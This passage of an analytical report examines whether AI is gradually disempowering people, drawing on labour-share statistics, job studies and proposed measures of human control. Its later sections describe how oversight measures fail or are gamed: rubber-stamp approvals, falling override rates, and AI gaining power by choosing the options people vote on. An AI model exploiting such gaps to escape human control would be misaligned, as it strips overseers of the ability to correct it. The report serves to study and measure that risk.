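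These results depend on what else the model includes. If 10% of income goes to a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and labour stops being scarce after 25 years. If AI also automates research, technology improves faster and raises the wage that workers fall back to. Korinek and Suh also consider "nostalgic" jobs, such as priest or judge, which a society might reserve for people even if machines could do them, and enough of these jobs would keep labour scarce.

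In a version of the model where workers have unequal skills, a shrinking group at the top could earn more and more while most people's wages collapsed. The average wage could then stay high long after the typical worker's wage had fallen.

### Which statistic would move first

Steady or rising wages in the early phase cannot distinguish the threshold version of the disempowerment argument from ordinary technical progress. Suppose that capital in the worked example had grown to 5.4 instead of 3 by the time machines could do 70% of the tasks. The wage would then be about 2.8 and the labour share would still be 50%. Wages would grow strongly in both economies, but workers' share of income would drop by 14 percentage points only in the economy with less capital.

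The labour share is therefore the better early indicator, but how much warning it gives depends on how strongly tasks complement one another. In another case that Korinek and Suh work out, with ten units of capital per worker and an elasticity of 0.2, wages rise until machines can do a little over 80% of the tasks, then fall by about 85%. Putting the same values into the production function gives a labour share of 99% when machines can do 70% of tasks, 91% at 80% and only 14% at 90%, so it gives little warning of the fall in wages. In the 20-year scenario, too, the labour share falls rapidly only after about year 14.

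A steady labour share in 2026 would thus be compatible with the threshold version, and a slowly falling one with business as usual. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) identifies the distribution of task complexity as the key difference between the scenarios, and that distribution concerns tasks that machines cannot do yet. Income statistics can show whether automation is currently outpacing investment, but they contain almost no information about whether the complexity of human tasks has an upper limit, so evidence about that limit has to come from what AI systems can do.

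A fast and lasting fall in the labour share would be more informative, because it is unlikely under business as usual. Even then, a few bad years could be misleading, because in the burst scenario wages and labour's scarcity both recover without any policy change.

### The US labour share in 2026

The US labour share is falling. In the second quarter of 2026 it reached 52.8% for businesses outside farming, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026). In the third quarter the share was 1.6% below its level a year earlier, a fall of a little under one percentage point, according to the agency's series *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026).

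A broader measure, pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, also reached a low of 49.6% in the third quarter, according to Commerce Department figures in Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). If the rest of the year is similar, 2026 will be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

Most of the decline in labour's share of income happened before language models existed. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, shows the business series falling from a peak of 66.2% in late 1960 to mostly between 54 and 57% since 2010. At most about four of the roughly 13 points lost can have come since the release of ChatGPT. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, dates the start of the fall to 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record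 low* (2026). Kulveit and colleagues cite a century of stability from a different dataset, but on the official business measure any such stability had ended more than 20 years before they wrote.

Economists have offered several explanations for the fall, and none of them needs AI:

- Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Audoly, Guerin and colleagues (2026), in *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share*, compared the recent fall with earlier ones. They found that the labour share moves with the business cycle much as it did before, and that reallocation contributes about as much as it used to. This makes the fall look more like a continuation than something new.
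- Cho and Williams (2026), in *The R\*–Labor Share Nexus*, link the falling share to the natural rate of interest, roughly the rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy. Both have fallen over the past quarter century, and in their model common structural changes affect both.
- Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick attribute about a third of the decline to tax. Business owners now report as profit some income that they used to report as pay. The economist Jared Bernstein, in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, summarises their work.
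- Phillips emphasises workers' weaker bargaining position, and GDN Online names weaker unions and globalisation.
- Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, attributes the gap between productivity and pay to a decade of automation, capital spending and cautious hiring after firms overstaffed following the pandemic. Shopifreaks' *Workers’ share of US income falls to a record low of 52.8%* (2026) reports his view that the productivity gains mostly predate AI.

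Immigration policy is another suggested cause of labour's low share. The economist Beach, whom Talking Points Memo interviewed for *U.S. Workers Are Getting Record-Low Compensation Based on Their Productivity*, thinks the removal of immigrants, which slowed the growth of the workforce, may matter more than corporate greed. Korinek and Suh's model predicts the opposite effect, because fewer workers make labour scarcer and its share larger. Either Beach's explanation is wrong or the model leaves out something that affects the share.

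The tax explanation makes it harder to test whether AI is lowering the labour share. Zidar and Zwick find that the missing labour income is mostly in professional services, finance and health care. The first two consist largely of office work that language models can help with, so if the labour share fell fastest in industries that adopted AI early, the cause could be a change in tax reporting rather than automation. Researchers would have to add back the reclassified income before comparing industries, or else compare firms whose owners face the same tax rules.

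Revisions are another problem. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first put the share for the last quarter of 2025 at 53.8%, a record low. Two months later the figure for that quarter was 54.4% (Neil Sethi, 2026, *Productivity*). The first estimate for early 2026 was 54.1%, and Quartz (2026) reported a revision to 53.7%. Revisions of about half a percentage point are large when the change over a whole year is less than one point. One or two quarters of data are therefore of little use, and they also take months to publish.

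Pay has not moved consistently with the labour share either. After inflation, hourly compensation was 1.4% higher than a year earlier in the first quarter of 2026 (Indeed's Hiring Lab, 2026) and 0.1% lower in the second (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). The labour share was at a record low in both quarters. The first quarter resembles the second row of the worked example, with better pay and a smaller share, but the same combination could arise if employers gained bargaining power.

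So far, the labour share gives the early-effects version only slight support. It is moving in the direction this version predicts, but it was already doing so two decades earlier. Researchers can look for AI's contribution more directly by studying individual jobs and firms.

### Influence that the labour share misses

Even if measured perfectly, the labour share is an imperfect guide to workers' influence. It reflects what one more worker adds to output, but bargaining power also depends on what happens if many workers leave at once. In a rough calculation using the production function, nine in ten workers in the example go on strike and the rest do whatever work is most useful. Output falls by 82% when machines can do half the tasks, 76% when they can do 70%, 50% when they can do 90%, and only 5% when they can do 99%.

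Workers who receive 11% of income could therefore still halve production by striking, if they could organise it. In this example, their share of income falls early, while their ability to stop the economy lasts much longer and then mostly disappears between 90% and 99% automation. Since Kulveit and colleagues' argument relies on societies needing people, the later loss may matter more. The example fits the early-effects version if people's influence comes from income, and the threshold version if it comes from being indispensable.

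The labour share also doesn't show who owns the capital. Korinek and Suh's model has a single household that owns everything, so in the last row of the table the household has an income of 21 even though its wage is back to 1. In a real country, someone with no savings would have only the wage. The labour share also counts chief executives' salaries as labour income.

The model has no government, voters or culture. Officials could hand decisions to AI while the labour share stayed at 60%, and citizens could keep firm control of a state funded mostly by income from capital.

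## What early studies of jobs and firms can and cannot test

National income figures mix AI's effects with everything else that affects an economy. Studies of individual jobs and firms can isolate AI's effects better, because they compare people whose work AI affects a lot with people whose work it affects little. Most of these studies bear on only one claim in the gradual disempowerment argument, that economies are coming to rely less on human labour. A fall in employment caused by AI would be evidence that the process has begun, but not that anyone has lost influence as a result.

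### Young workers in exposed occupations

The largest effect so far appears in US payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. It ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could take on or speed up, then divides them into five groups. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). In July 2025 the gap was 15%.

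Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. Total employment at these firms grew by about 6%, and even the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 4%, which agrees with the Yale Budget Lab's 2025 finding of no widespread job losses. Firms hired fewer young people rather than laying more of them off, and base pay hardly changed. The decline among young workers is steepest in occupations where people mostly use Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it to help with their own work.

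Whether AI caused the gap is much less certain, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive. Education is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and young graduates could be struggling for other reasons, such as disrupted teaching during the pandemic. Young workers' employment fell by 18 percentage points more in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduces the difference to 9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a relative fall of 20 points to a relative rise of 1. But the adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect, because AI is especially good at textbook knowledge. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the two estimates as a range.

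Exposed occupations had also done unusually well during the pandemic. Their position relative to the least exposed improved by 13 points up to mid-2020 and has since worsened by about 30. A return to normal could explain the first 13 points of that decline, but the return was complete by late 2022, and the decline continued for more than three years after that.

Critics have suggested that the real cause was the rise in interest rates that began in March 2022. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, reply that interest rates affect employment in general but do not explain why entry-level hiring fell so disproportionately. In the payroll data, adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates leaves the 18-point estimate almost unchanged. But the measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so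 it may miss the effect of higher rates on office work.

*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, supports the payroll findings with government records, comparing industries within each state. In the fifth of industries most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, again because firms hired less. Monetary policy may explain up to a quarter of the relative decline by mid-2025. Tucker also finds that hiring dropped immediately. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI replaced these workers, because hardly any firm could have reorganised its work around a chatbot in the first months after the release. Either employers hired less because of what they expected AI to do, or something else changed at about the same time.

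One possible explanation is the weak job market. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* identifies a low rate of hiring across the economy as a major cause of young graduates' difficulties. A general slowdown could hit exposed occupations harder because more of their workers start after university, at 22 or later, and so depend on firms hiring at that time. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar divergence in jobs that don't require a degree, which this explanation doesn't predict.

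The size of the payroll gap probably doesn't apply to the whole country, because ADP's clients are larger than average and the sample contains unusually many people in exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points in the Census Bureau's large American Community Survey of households. The survey's confidence interval runs from a fall of 5.5 points to a rise of about 1, so it excludes the payroll figure, although changes in how the bureau weights responses may have distorted the comparison. The two estimates are close in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points, and differ mainly in education, health and public administration. Young people's employment has therefore clearly fallen behind in exposed office work, but the national effect could be small.

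### Firms that adopted AI and firms that did not

ADP anonymises its clients, so nobody can use its data to check whether the firms that hire fewer young people are the ones that use AI. Danish data make this check possible. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links a late-2024 survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to official monthly records of pay and hours up to December 2024. The workers were in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accounting, journalism, software development and teaching. The paper compares how chatbot users and similar non-users had fared since ChatGPT's release. It also compares workplaces that encouraged chatbots with those that did not.

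The estimated effects on earnings, hours and wages are close to zero, and the confidence intervals exclude average effects larger than 2%. The same is true of people who use chatbots every day and of those who report saving more than an hour a day. Total hours at workplaces that encourage chatbots also showed no change, with effects larger than 2% again ruled out. The method can detect effects where they exist, since it found that by the end of 2024 chatbot users were working more in newly entered occupations than non-users, by about 4% of a full-time job.

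Denmark has also lost early-career jobs in several exposed occupations. But the share of early-career workers changed no differently at workplaces that encourage chatbots than at others, and Humlum and Vestergaard can rule out a difference of more than a third of a percentage point. They conclude that adoption explains at most a small fraction of the national decline, but their estimates leave room for a somewhat larger one. About 43% of workplaces encourage chatbots, so adoption could have lowered the national share by at most 0.43 × 0.33, or 0.14 percentage points. The share fell by about 0.6 points in total, so adoption could still account for almost a quarter of the decline.

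A comparison between adopters and non-adopters also misses any effect that the two groups share. If every law firm in Copenhagen stopped hiring trainees because the partners expected AI to do trainees' work, firms that already used chatbots would look the same as the rest. Humlum and Vestergaard mention such anticipatory hiring freezes as a possible cause of the decline. They argue that effects on non-users are small, partly because 99.5% of non-users say that AI has not affected their earnings. But they surveyed only people who had a job in one of the 11 occupations, so their survey missed graduates who were never hired.

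Workers can also lose bargaining power without losing their jobs. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, combine US household surveys with data on hiring and job openings. Since language models arrived, job-finding and job-switching rates have fallen more for people with high AI exposure and adoption than for others, and the activities within their jobs have changed more. The Danish chatbot users, however, changed occupation more often than non-users. Both findings can be true if chatbots help individuals move while the job market for their occupation slows. The US finding matters for the disempowerment argument because employees who can easily leave are better able to refuse an employer's demands. But it is weak evidence that AI has reduced workers' bargaining power, since job-finding also depends on a hiring slowdown that hits some occupations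 harder than others.

### What executives report

Researchers can also ask the people who make hiring decisions. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, mostly between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% of the firms used AI. More than 90% of the executives reported no effect on employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89% reported no effect on sales per employee.

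The same executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years, which would mean about 1.75 million fewer jobs in the four countries. American employees who answered the same questions expect AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5%. Executives probably know more about their firms' hiring plans than employees do, but their forecasts leave out firms that don't exist yet.

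Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, asked 734 US finance executives at the end of 2025 how they expected AI to change their workforce in 2026. Scaled up to the economy, the answers imply a loss of about 502,000 jobs, with a 95% confidence interval from 262,000 to 741,000. That is less than 0.4% of the workforce, and the researchers warn that official statistics might not show an effect of this size. The estimate is rough because the executives chose from ranges, so expected cuts of 1% and 5% both count as 3%.

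Profits bear on a different part of the argument, the prediction that managers will face pressure to replace people. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. So at most companies, the pressure cannot yet come from profits they have seen themselves. It could come from fear of falling behind, or from a few competitors' large gains, which a count of companies would not show.

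Executives may also overestimate how much AI helps their firms. Baslandze and colleagues find that executives perceive larger productivity gains from AI than their firms' revenue and employment figures imply. The researchers think this gap probably reflects delayed revenue and improvements in quality, but over-optimism among executives would also produce it.

The table compares the precision of the main estimates. The smallest detectable effect is the effect size a study would have had about a four-in-five chance of finding, calculated here from the published margins of error.

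| Study and outcome | Data up to | Estimate (95% confidence interval) | Smallest detectable effect | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues: employment of 22- to 25-year-olds, most against least exposed fifth | June 2026 | −18 points (−25 to −11) | 10 points | Employers need fewer new workers |
| The same, adjusted for education | June 2026 | −9 points (−20 to +1) | 15 points | Employers need fewer new workers |
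| Humlum and Vestergaard: chatbot users' earnings | December 2024 | About 0 (within ±2%) | Just under 3% | AI use changes what a worker is worth to an employer |
| Humlum and Vestergaard: early-career share at workplaces that encourage chatbots | December 2024 | About 0 (within ±0.33 points) | About 0.5 points | Firms that adopt AI replace junior staff |
| Baslandze and colleagues: expected job change in 2026 | End of 2025 | −502,000 (−741,000 to −262,000) | 340,000 jobs, or about 0.25% | Employers intend to replace people |
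| Yotzov and colleagues: executives who report no effect on jobs | January 2026 | Over 90% (about ±1 point in a random sample) | Whatever an executive would notice | Firms have already replaced people |

The payroll estimate that adjusts for education shows a 9-point fall, but the analysis could reliably detect only falls of 15 points or more. The estimate is therefore weak evidence that AI had no effect, even though it doesn't rule out zero. The Danish estimates are much more precise, but their data end 18 months earlier.

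### Whether people invest less in skills

If firms invest less in human skills, as predicted, junior hiring should fall, because firms usually have to train new staff before they earn back their cost. In the US, junior hiring is falling while experienced workers keep their jobs, as the prediction implies.

In Denmark, early-career jobs declined no faster at firms that had adopted AI than at firms that had not. This counts against the idea that chatbots replaced junior staff, but it fits the idea that employers *expected* AI to replace them, since that expectation could reduce hiring at both kinds of firm. The immediate drop in hiring that Tucker found would fit this explanation too. However, higher interest rates or general caution after the pandemic would also fit both findings, because they would affect adopters and non-adopters alike.

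Researchers could use executives' expectations to separate these explanations. In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, 44% of companies described roles that they thought AI would replace to some degree, and 50% said it would replace none. If expectations are driving the decline, the first group should have cut junior hiring and training more than the second, even among firms that barely use AI. Researchers could check this by linking the survey answers to payroll records. Revelio Labs, which sells workforce data, already distinguishes anticipation of AI from adoption of it in its *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026), for employers' hiring plans and workers' investment in skills.

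Some firms are spending more on training because of AI. In Denmark, 39% of firms that encourage chatbot use also train their workers in it, according to Humlum and Vestergaard. Whether this training makes up for fewer junior jobs depends on the skills it teaches. Someone who has learned to prompt a chatbot to write contracts, but has never drafted a contract themselves, may struggle to spot its mistakes.

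University enrolment is a more direct measure of what individuals expect. In autumn 2026, undergraduate enrolment in US computer and information science programmes fell by more than 12%, according to National Student Clearinghouse figures reported by Business Standard (October 2026) in *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs*. Over two years, undergraduate enrolment fell by 18% and graduate enrolment by 27%. Most of the undergraduate decline came in the second year, when AI agents were becoming much better at programming.

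But total undergraduate enrolment in the United States rose slightly in the same autumn. Students seem to be changing subject instead of giving up on education, which looks like ordinary adaptation. They may also be reacting to the current job market. Young programmers have had trouble finding work since 2022, whatever the reason, and computing enrolment also fell after the dot-com crash, long before anyone expected AI to write software. Graduate programmes in computing depend heavily on foreign students, so stricter visa rules could explain part of the larger decline in graduate enrolment.

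A better test would measure enrolment in subjects where graduates still find jobs easily but people expect AI to take over the work. If enrolment fell there too, a weak job market could not explain it. So far, the evidence supports the prediction in one field at most.

### Why null results are hard to read

Averages can hide large effects on small groups. In the ADP data, people aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of employees, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations. An 11% fall in employment among those workers would therefore reduce total employment by at most about 0.6%. The Danish study could not have detected a change that small, because it can exclude only changes of more than 2% in a workplace's total hours. Narrower groups are hard to study with household surveys, which include too few people of a given age in a given occupation. Brookings' *Research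 on AI and the labor market* describes the evidence as inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups as premature.

Slow adoption is another possible reason for small effects. Even at Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots, paid for a company version and offered training, only 28% of workers used them daily in late 2024. The executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Estimates of how many firms have adopted AI also differ widely. Yotzov and colleagues found 69% across the four countries they surveyed, while a Census Bureau survey found 18% of US businesses in December 2025.

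Kapoor and colleagues think organisations change slowly, so null results could continue for years even with very capable AI. The Danish survey gives this view some support. About 35% of the new tasks AI has created consist of reviewing its output or checking that it complies with rules, and 26% consist of fitting it into existing work. About 85% of users spend the time they save on other tasks. Danish employers seem to be rearranging work before changing how much of it people do.

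Slow adoption can't fully explain the lack of an effect on earnings, because Humlum and Vestergaard found none among daily users either. Perhaps the chatbots of 2024 were not good enough to change how much employers needed these workers, or perhaps firms need years to reorganise even after their staff use AI every day. Future data could distinguish these explanations. If firms need time to reorganise, effects should grow with the number of years a firm has used AI. If the chatbots were too weak, effects should appear soon after better models do, at new and old adopters alike. The second result would be more worrying, because it would mean that slow-moving organisations offer people little protection once AI is good enough.

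Hidden use can also make effects look smaller. At Danish workplaces with no AI initiative, 41% of workers had used chatbots at work. Encouragement raises this to 76%, so the two types of workplace differ in use by only 35 percentage points. If using a chatbot changed a worker's hours by 4%, average hours would differ by only 1.4% between them, which is within the margin of error.

Comparing individual users with non-users avoids that problem but relies on people to admit that they use chatbots. If a fifth of the reported non-users were actually users, the measured difference would be a fifth too small, and the true upper limit on the effect would be 2.5% instead of 2%. Concealment on this scale could hide only a small effect. Danish workers also had little reason to lie, since the national statistics office ran the survey and only about 6% of employers prohibited chatbots. Concealment is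 a bigger problem in surveys of executives, who can't attribute effects to AI use they don't know about.

The most serious limitation is that the studies describe older AI than readers have in mind. Humlum and Vestergaard published their results in March 2026, but their data end in December 2024. Their respondents used chatbots, not the agents of December 2026. AI can also change a great deal during a single study. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that AI's score on a set of software engineering problems rose from 4.4% to 71.7% between 2023 and 2024.

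The Danish result is therefore a fair test of whether the AI of 2023 and 2024 had changed pay and hours in exposed occupations, and it counts against the early-effects version. It provides little evidence about agents. The US payroll data are more recent, but the main ranking of occupations is still based on what GPT-4 could do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly solve this by repeating the analysis with records of how people used Claude, published up to April 2026, and the decline among young workers is still linked to automation.

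### Keeping the job and losing the say

None of these studies measures influence, and employment is a poor substitute for it. A bank might introduce AI that recommends which loan applications to approve. Its loan officers could keep the same salary and hours but have to make a decision every two minutes, which leaves no time to disagree with the AI. Every study above would record no effect. An insurer might instead dismiss half its claims staff and give the rest the time and authority to overturn any decision the AI makes. An employment study would find a large effect, although people still control the outcome.

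The surveys offer some evidence on this but cannot settle it. Many of the Danish workers with new tasks now check what AI produces, but they may be supervising it or simply approving its output. The large US firms surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues expect AI to improve the speed and accuracy of their decisions by about 3% in 2026, one of the biggest gains they foresee. This indicates that AI contributes to decisions, but not whether managers could still make them without it.

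The decline in junior hiring might eventually reduce human influence, even though junior staff have little now. People who are 24 in 2026 will be 38 in 2040, when many of them would normally be running departments and judging other people's work. If fewer of them have learned that work, fewer will be able to tell whether AI is doing it well. This could happen without anyone losing a job or power they already had. To test for it, researchers would have to follow the young people these firms did not hire and see whether they gained comparable experience elsewhere. The ADP data can't show this, because some of them may have joined small firms and start-ups that the sample barely covers.

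## Measuring whether delegation to AI reduces human control

Heavy use of AI can mean that people have more control over their work, or less. A programmer who lets AI write all her code may be able to build what she had in mind, or she may be releasing software that she doesn't understand and can't change without the AI. Statistics on AI use would look the same in both cases. David Krueger, who co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper, writes in *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* (January 2026) that many proposed measures fail to separate empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that "good empowerment looks a lot like bad disempowerment". He had once suggested tracking sexually transmitted diseases, but a steep fall could mean either that people had retreated from each other into virtual reality or that public health had improved.

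Delegation means handing a task or decision to an AI system. It becomes dependence when people can no longer do the work without AI as well as they could before, or can't take it back without undue expense or difficulty. Dependence reinforces itself when the lost ability leads people to delegate more, and they lose more ability as a result. The gradual disempowerment argument requires this reinforcement, because people keep their influence if they can easily undo the delegation, and the loss stops growing if dependence levels off.

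The feedback also has to be strong enough, or delegation will level off. Suppose a hospital hands another 10% of its diagnoses to AI, and the resulting loss of skill leads doctors to hand over another 5%. If that further loss of skill leads them to hand over another 2.5%, and so on, the total increase approaches 20%. In general, an initial increase $d$ grows to $d/(1-g)$, where $g$ is the further delegation that each unit of delegation causes. If $g$ is 1 or more, delegation grows until there is nothing left to hand over. A study that finds that delegation reduces skill has therefore tested only half of the loop, because it hasn't shown whether people with less skill delegate more.

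### Indicators of AI's role

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. They would also monitor how much cultural content AI produces and how much governments and courts use AI. They leave open Krueger's problem of how to tell whether AI is adding to human influence or displacing it.

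AI's share of GDP, which seems like the simplest indicator, is hard to define because there is no obvious way to divide up what people and AI produce together. Suppose ten lawyers produce $2 million worth of work a year on their own and $4 million with AI, which can do nothing without them. Taking away the AI would halve their output, so its share could be 50%. Taking away the lawyers would end all output, so they could be credited with all of it and AI's share would be zero. If the share is measured by what the firm pays its AI supplier, say $100,000, it would be 2.5%. If a statistical agency applied one of these definitions consistently, the trend might still be informative, even though the level would mean very little.

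The share of decisions delegated to AI depends on what counts as a decision. A retailer's AI might change 10,000 prices a day while the board makes one decision, to close a third of the shops. Counting only major decisions helps, but someone then has to judge which decisions are major and who really made them.

Unsupervised spending comes closer to measuring control, because it depends on whether a person approved each purchase. But it is easy to game. A manager could approve a day's 5,000 purchases with one click, and unsupervised spending would drop to zero even though nobody had looked at any of them.

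These indicators mostly measure what AI does, but human influence doesn't necessarily shrink as AI's role grows. The website *Tracking AI Influence*, which collects metrics of AI's influence over important functions of society, has the same limitation.

Kulveit, Deger Turan and others have been working on a Gradual Disempowerment Index. In August 2025, Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that the project was still writing concrete questions for experts and skilled forecasters to answer with probabilities, and had not yet produced a series of measurements. The questions are hard to write because they require defining what it means for a group of people to want something and be unable to get it. But good questions would be useful even before there were any data, because people who disagree about disempowerment would have to commit to predictions in advance.

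Duvenaud also expects people to manipulate whichever measures matter most. For example, if a future society tried to guarantee humans at least 10% of GDP, hybrids of people and AI might campaign to count as human. Few decisions depend on these indicators in 2026, so firms and governments have little reason to distort them yet, which is a good argument for starting to measure now.

### A five-member committee

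In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) of RAND, a policy research organisation, start from people's place in decisions instead of AI's output. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. Their model relies on decisive coalitions, groups that can settle a decision if their members agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would end this power. Moon and Boudreaux propose measuring the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and who belongs to them.

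Suppose a committee of five people awards contracts by majority vote. Any three members can settle a decision, so there are ten minimal coalitions. Adding the groups of four and five gives 16 decisive coalitions. The table shows how these numbers change under four other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Decisive coalitions | Minimal coalitions | Members in each minimal coalition | Minimal coalitions that include AI |
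|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five people, three votes needed | 16 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Two people lose their seats, two votes needed | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| AI takes one person's seat, three votes needed | 16 | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| AI joins as a sixth member, four votes needed | 22 | 15 | 4 | 10 |
| AI picks the shortlist, three of the five people choose from it | 16 | 10 | 4 | 10 |

When two people lose their seats, perhaps because AI now does their part of the work, the coalitions become fewer and smaller but remain entirely human. A metric that tracked only whether coalition members are human would not detect this change.

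If AI gains a sixth vote, three people who agree can no longer decide alone and need either the AI or a fourth person. The AI's power is still limited, because it needs three people's votes to pass anything, and any four people can outvote it.

The AI gains more power by choosing the options than by voting on them. Suppose 20 companies bid for a contract and the AI shortlists two. Any three people can still decide the final vote, so a researcher who studied only the vote would conclude that nothing had changed. But a bid can win only if the AI shortlists it and three people then vote for it. Over the whole process, the AI belongs to all ten minimal coalitions, whereas it would belong to ten out of 15 if it had a vote instead. Moon and Boudreaux call this agenda control. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux describes it as the subtlest way for people to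 lose control, because they never learn about the options that AI leaves out.

The result changes if the members can overrule the shortlist. If any four members can award the contract to a bid that the AI rejected, the minimal coalitions are the same 15 as when the AI has a sixth vote. If any three can do so, the AI has no formal power. However, the members would have to read the 18 rejected bids to use this right, and the formal coalitions are the same whether or not they read them.

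In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. This could describe an AI that makes all the decisions, but also a human dictator or a five-member committee that requires unanimity. In the committee, the only decisive coalition is all five members, and each of them has a veto. The number of minimal coalitions is therefore hard to interpret without knowing their size and membership.

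Another difficulty is that one AI model could sit on many committees. If it had one vote in six on each of a thousand committees, it would look fairly weak on each, but its developer could change its votes on all of them with a single update. Counting those votes as the AI's would also hide who had gained power. If the model voted as its developer wanted, a few people would have gained influence at the expense of many others, which Tom Davidson considers likely.

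Moon and Boudreaux offer a way to measure whether people are losing control, but no evidence that they are. Boudreaux says that RAND is developing "agency audits", which would assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making. Voting rules are often public, so researchers could already calculate the formal part of Moon and Boudreaux's measure for many boards and agencies, but it is much harder to find out who wrote the shortlist.

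### Overrides and rubber stamps

Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and whether AI's authority covers one task or many. Override rates are convenient because software can log them automatically, but a falling rate can support opposite interpretations.

Suppose an AI recommends decisions on benefit claims and is wrong in 10% of cases. An official who catches 80% of the errors, and never overrides a correct recommendation, overrides 8% of all recommendations. A year later, the override rate has fallen to 1.6%. The AI may have improved and now be wrong in only 2% of cases, with the official still catching 80% of the errors. Or the AI may still be wrong in 10% of cases, and the official may have stopped reading carefully and now catch only 16% of the errors. In 1,000 cases, four errors would get through in the first situation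 and 84 in the second.

To distinguish the careful official from the careless one, Krueger proposes sending reviewers cases they should flag and checking whether they do. With 25 planted errors, the careful official would catch about 20 and the careless one about four. Airports already test screeners' attention this way, using X-ray machines that insert images of weapons into scans of real luggage.

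A reader of Krueger's post objected that planted errors tend to be the kind of failure that people expect. Planted errors also don't reveal institutional failures, such as when staff notice a problem but keep quiet for fear of liability, or when managers respond too slowly. The test should therefore include whether the flagged decision changes. An official could pass Krueger's test by catching every error, yet have no control because superiors always side with the AI.

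Krueger also suggests asking people whether they feel disempowered, and testing how well they can predict what a system will do. He argues that an artist who can realise a particular vision is empowered, whereas prompting an image generator is closer to curating what it happens to produce. Prediction matters because having many options doesn't empower people who can't tell what each option does. His example is an AI that gives you a remote control for the universe but doesn't tell you what the buttons do.

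Published data on overrides are scarce, and the best come from programming. Anthropic reported in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) that new users of Claude Code, its programming agent, let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for experienced users. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have replaced step-by-step approval with watching and stepping in when something looks wrong. Approvals and interruptions, measured separately, would therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether experienced users were giving up control.

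These figures show delegation, but it is unclear whether they also show dependence, because nobody checked whether the experienced users could still write the code themselves. Programmers are also unusually well placed to supervise AI because they can run a program to see if it works. An official who approves a benefit claim on an AI's advice may never find out that the AI was wrong.

Requiring approval for every step might not give people more control. Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argued in August 2026 that users may pay less attention if an agent keeps asking for approval, according to EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026). They also argued that long use of automation may erode the skills needed to supervise it. If they are right, statistics collected under a law requiring human approval could show extensive oversight when very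 little was taking place.

The table gives an assessment of which indicators have data and how someone could game them.

| Indicator | Data available | How to game it |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of GDP | National accounts do not separate it | Choose a convenient way to divide joint output |
| Major corporate decisions made by AI | Little beyond what firms report about themselves | Have a manager sign AI's decisions |
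| Unsupervised AI spending | Mostly in private company records | Approve purchases in bulk |
| Decisive coalitions | Voting rules are often public, but who sets the options rarely is | Keep people's votes and let AI choose the options |
| Override rate | Mostly in private logs, with some figures for programming agents | Override trivial recommendations to meet a quota |
| Planted errors caught | Only where an organisation runs the test | Plant obvious errors or warn the reviewers |
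| Performance without AI | A few studies in medicine and education | Practise just before the test |

The last two indicators take the most work to collect because someone has to set up a test, but they are the hardest to confuse with ordinary AI use.

### What users hand over in conversation

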